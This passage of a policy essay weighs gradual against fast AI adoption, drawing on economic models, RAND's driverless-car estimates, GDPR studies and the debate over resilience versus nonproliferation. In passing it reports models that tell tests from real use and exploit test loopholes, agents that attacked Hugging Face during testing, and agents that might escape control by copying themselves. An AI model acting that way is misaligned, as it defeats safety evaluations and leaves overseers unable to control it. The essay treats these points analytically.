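This result depends on a discount rate barely above the growth rate. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, with the other figures unchanged, the faster technology should reach every sector first, after about 32 years compared with 36 for the slower one. Faster growth also calls for faster adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Online Appendix*, find the same if damage does not grow with the technology's capability. They argue that many of the feared dangers of AI grow with capability, which is plausible for cyberattacks but much less so for wrongful arrests, since a more accurate face-matching program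 should cause fewer of them.

The case for gradual adoption holds under all these changes, but the length of the wait varies greatly. If the initial chance of disaster is 2 per cent instead of 20, full adoption takes about 14 years for the slower technology and 23 for the faster one. Acemoglu and Lensman chose 20 per cent by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk, so the figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not a timetable.

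Unregulated firms adopt a technology too early because they count only the damage they would bear. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that count only the square root of the damage, so that damage of four times output counts as only twice output. With the slower technology, such a firm switches after about 29 years when it should wait about 40. Firms may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

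A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems, but a government would need to know a great deal to set the rates. A single tax on all sectors would delay adoption without correcting the order in which sectors adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest letting low-damage sectors choose whether to adopt AI while barring high-damage ones from using it until a set date. They compare this to the EU AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk uses. Their model covers the use of AI and takes the pace of invention as given, so it supports restricting dangerous uses but doesn't directly support pausing the training of new models.

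### The case for finding out sooner

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the regulator learns about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2024) replies in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence* that some harms come to light only when people use the technology. His model has two periods, and wider use in the first makes it more likely that any harm will show before the second.

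Suppose, with invented figures and no discounting, that AI brings benefits of $1 billion in each of two periods but, if it is harmful, also does $3 billion of damage in each. A regulator thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that it is harmful. The expected damage of $1.05 billion is more than the benefit, so a regulator who could not learn anything would forbid AI. But if everyone uses AI in the first period, the regulator will find out for certain whether it is harmful. That costs $50 million on average in the first period. In the second, there is a 65 per cent chance that AI is safe and brings $1 billion, and if it is harmful, everyone stops using it. Over both periods, society gains $600 million on average.

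With these figures, full use is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below 50 per cent. Without learning, the limit would be 33 per cent. (Gans's draft has a minus sign in this formula where his own derivation gives a plus. The misprint would raise the limit to 100 per cent.)

If nobody can stop using AI once they have started, full use loses an average of $50 million per period. The regulator does best by allowing about 46 per cent of full use at first, which gains about $100 million. So even a pessimist should allow some use of a technology that people cannot give up, if using it is the only way to learn about it and the pessimist's doubts are not too strong.

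Gans summarises how the chance to learn should change the speed of adoption in the first period. Here, an optimist is a regulator who would allow AI based on current evidence, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| | People can stop using AI | People cannot stop using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harm shows only through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| Harm shows without use | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

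The crucial disagreement is over whether people can learn about the harm without using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed, for simplicity, that people can, and they suggest studying small experiments in a few sectors next. Neither answer is right for AI as a whole, because some of its harms are much easier to find in advance than others.

### One harm on each side

The danger of long, intimate conversations with chatbots fits Gans's assumption. Tests of single replies missed it, and it became apparent after huge numbers of people had used the products. Changing course was also possible, since OpenAI replaced its default model within months.

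However, Gans calls adoption reversible if people can stop using the technology, even if stopping doesn't undo what it did to them. He counts damage in the first period, but lets later benefits outweigh it. The parents of a teenager who died after months of such conversations may not agree that later benefits to other people can make up for what was, in effect, an experiment on their child.

Help with biological weapons fits Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption much better. Researchers can test a model's knowledge of virology, or watch novices try harmless laboratory tasks with its help, without waiting for an attack. A mistake may also be impossible to reverse. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model. If testing before such a release takes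 three months and could reveal a serious danger, there is little to gain by skipping it.

Testing is becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. A developer may therefore learn too little from testing about a danger that would be too harmful to discover in use. Tests can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing.

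Older technologies show how slow a reversal can be. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, recalls that Thomas Midgley invented both leaded petrol and the refrigerant freon. Governments eventually pushed industry towards safer substitutes for both, but leaded petrol went on sale in 1923 and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Gans also mentions petrol cars, which competed with electric ones at the start of the twentieth century. People have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more, but drivers have only recently begun to switch back to electric ones in large numbers.

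### What rules cost

Rules can also do harm, mainly by delaying benefits. The victims are hard to identify, since nobody can name the people a delayed medicine would have saved.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimates how many lives could be lost by delaying driverless cars. It compares two possible futures for the United States. In one, people can buy driverless cars from 2020, when the cars are only 10 per cent safer than the average driver, and the cars improve until they are about 90 per cent safer by 2035. In the other, regulators insist on near-perfection and the cars arrive in 2040. By 2070, early introduction would save 1.1 million lives and late introduction would save 580,000.

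Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios, and in every one, introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the long run. The full study, quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, found the same when the alternative was to wait for cars that were 75 per cent safer. As in Gans's model, learning depends on use, because the cars improve by driving more miles on real roads.

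These results come from a model, and Kalra did not conclude that cars should go on sale as soon as they beat the average driver. She warned that a public backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry, and thought the right answer was probably somewhere in between. There was also no accepted way to tell whether a car was 10 per cent safer. RAND disclosed that her husband ran a driverless-vehicle company at the time and said he had no influence on the work.

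A stronger reply is that, judging by serious crashes, Waymo's cautious approach had by January 2025 produced cars about as safe as those that arrive in 2040 in RAND's strict scenario, so caution need not have delayed such cars by anything like 20 years. Still, if Waymo's safety record would hold up outside its chosen areas, then every year that Americans there drive themselves, some people die in crashes that its cars would have avoided.

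The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offers evidence from a rule that governments enforced. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and estimated that the law drove out about a third of them and that launches of new apps fell by half. They put the long-run loss to consumers at about a third of the value they got from apps. That estimate leaves out the law's main benefit, whatever people gained in privacy. A few of the missing apps might have become very popular, but others may have been viable only because they could collect data freely.

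The GDPR also helped large companies at first. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors in the week after the law took effect. The websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, such as Google and Facebook, which made the market 17 per cent more concentrated. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. Critics who fear that AI rules will entrench today's leading companies can cite this as a precedent, though most of the effect was temporary.

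Some critics would rather rely on lawsuits after harm occurs. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that making companies pay for harm often works better than banning a technology in advance, because companies then take possible harm into account without giving up technologies that turn out to be safe. But he limits the harm in his model to a modest multiple of the technology's benefits and does not consider companies that cannot pay, so his result provides little evidence about catastrophes.

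Lawsuits can discourage invention too. In his paper on adoption, Gans cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent when it seemed that the courts might extend product liability. Patients had sued over faulty jaw implants, and suppliers of plastics stopped selling to implant makers for fear of being sued themselves. In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers of raw materials from such suits. The episode is evidence against badly aimed liability at least as much as against regulation, and it weakens the idea that relying on existing law has no drawbacks. Gans also cites research by Galasso and Luo in which companies responded to safety fears by inventing safer technology, so the total number of patents can be a poor guide to what patients lose.

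### Limiting access or preparing for harm

Restrictions on AI can also reduce people's freedom. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make this argument in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

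Kapoor and Narayanan mainly criticize nonproliferation, meaning policy that limits who may build or obtain dangerous AI capabilities. Nuclear nonproliferation has needed a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military force. It has been enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. AI requires no similarly scarce ingredient, since its core methods are public and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and license new releases, and it might end up controlling what researchers can publish. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a single discovery that made training much cheaper could still make all these restrictions ineffective.

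Opponents of early regulation recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This is a good reason not to assume that a technology that looks dangerous will do more harm than good. But encryption mainly protects people, whereas a model that can break into computers is useful for both attack and defence.

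Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand, absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. They point to fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, so fuzzers became a standard part of defence. For AI, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids find their own weaknesses. They also want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker had used AI.

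They admit that governments' record on resilience has been "underwhelming". Resilience needs legislators to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Bengio and colleagues say resilience is also neglected because its benefits are spread so widely that no single organisation has much incentive to pay for them. They describe current efforts as uneven and largely untested. Private money may help. A resilience fund set up by Microsoft and OpenAI had only $2 million, but the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include resilience.

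This admission damages Kapoor and Narayanan's case more than they acknowledge. If a government rejects restrictions because resilience would work better, and then fails to fund resilience, its citizens have neither protection.

The two policies can also support each other. As an invented example, suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, and hospitals need 12 months to fix them. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, hospitals are exposed for 12 months. If it gives defenders a four-month start, they are exposed for eight. If the government also pays for enough engineers to halve the repair time, they are exposed for two. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, so they and supporters of nonproliferation disagree partly about what governments should do with the months they gain.

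### Harms that nobody can absorb

Resilience works best when people can repair the damage. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, and a bank can refund a customer. But stockpiled vaccines and quick quarantines can only limit the deaths from an epidemic, and no society could recover from human extinction. For such harms, nearly all the protection has to come beforehand. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage over defenders in biology and that AI may increase it.

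Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a would-be bioterrorist still has to obtain materials and equipment, so governments can intervene at those later steps. This is a good answer if governments do intervene. But a rule requiring every seller of synthetic DNA to screen its orders is also imposed before the harm is seen. It restricts sellers who have done nothing wrong, and it is worth having because the burden of screening is small compared with the harm of an epidemic.

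Their answer works less well for AI agents that escape control. An agent that can copy itself to other computers does not need to order anything from a laboratory. The best place to stop it is on the developer's own machines, and preparation by hospitals or power companies cannot replace proper isolation by the developer.
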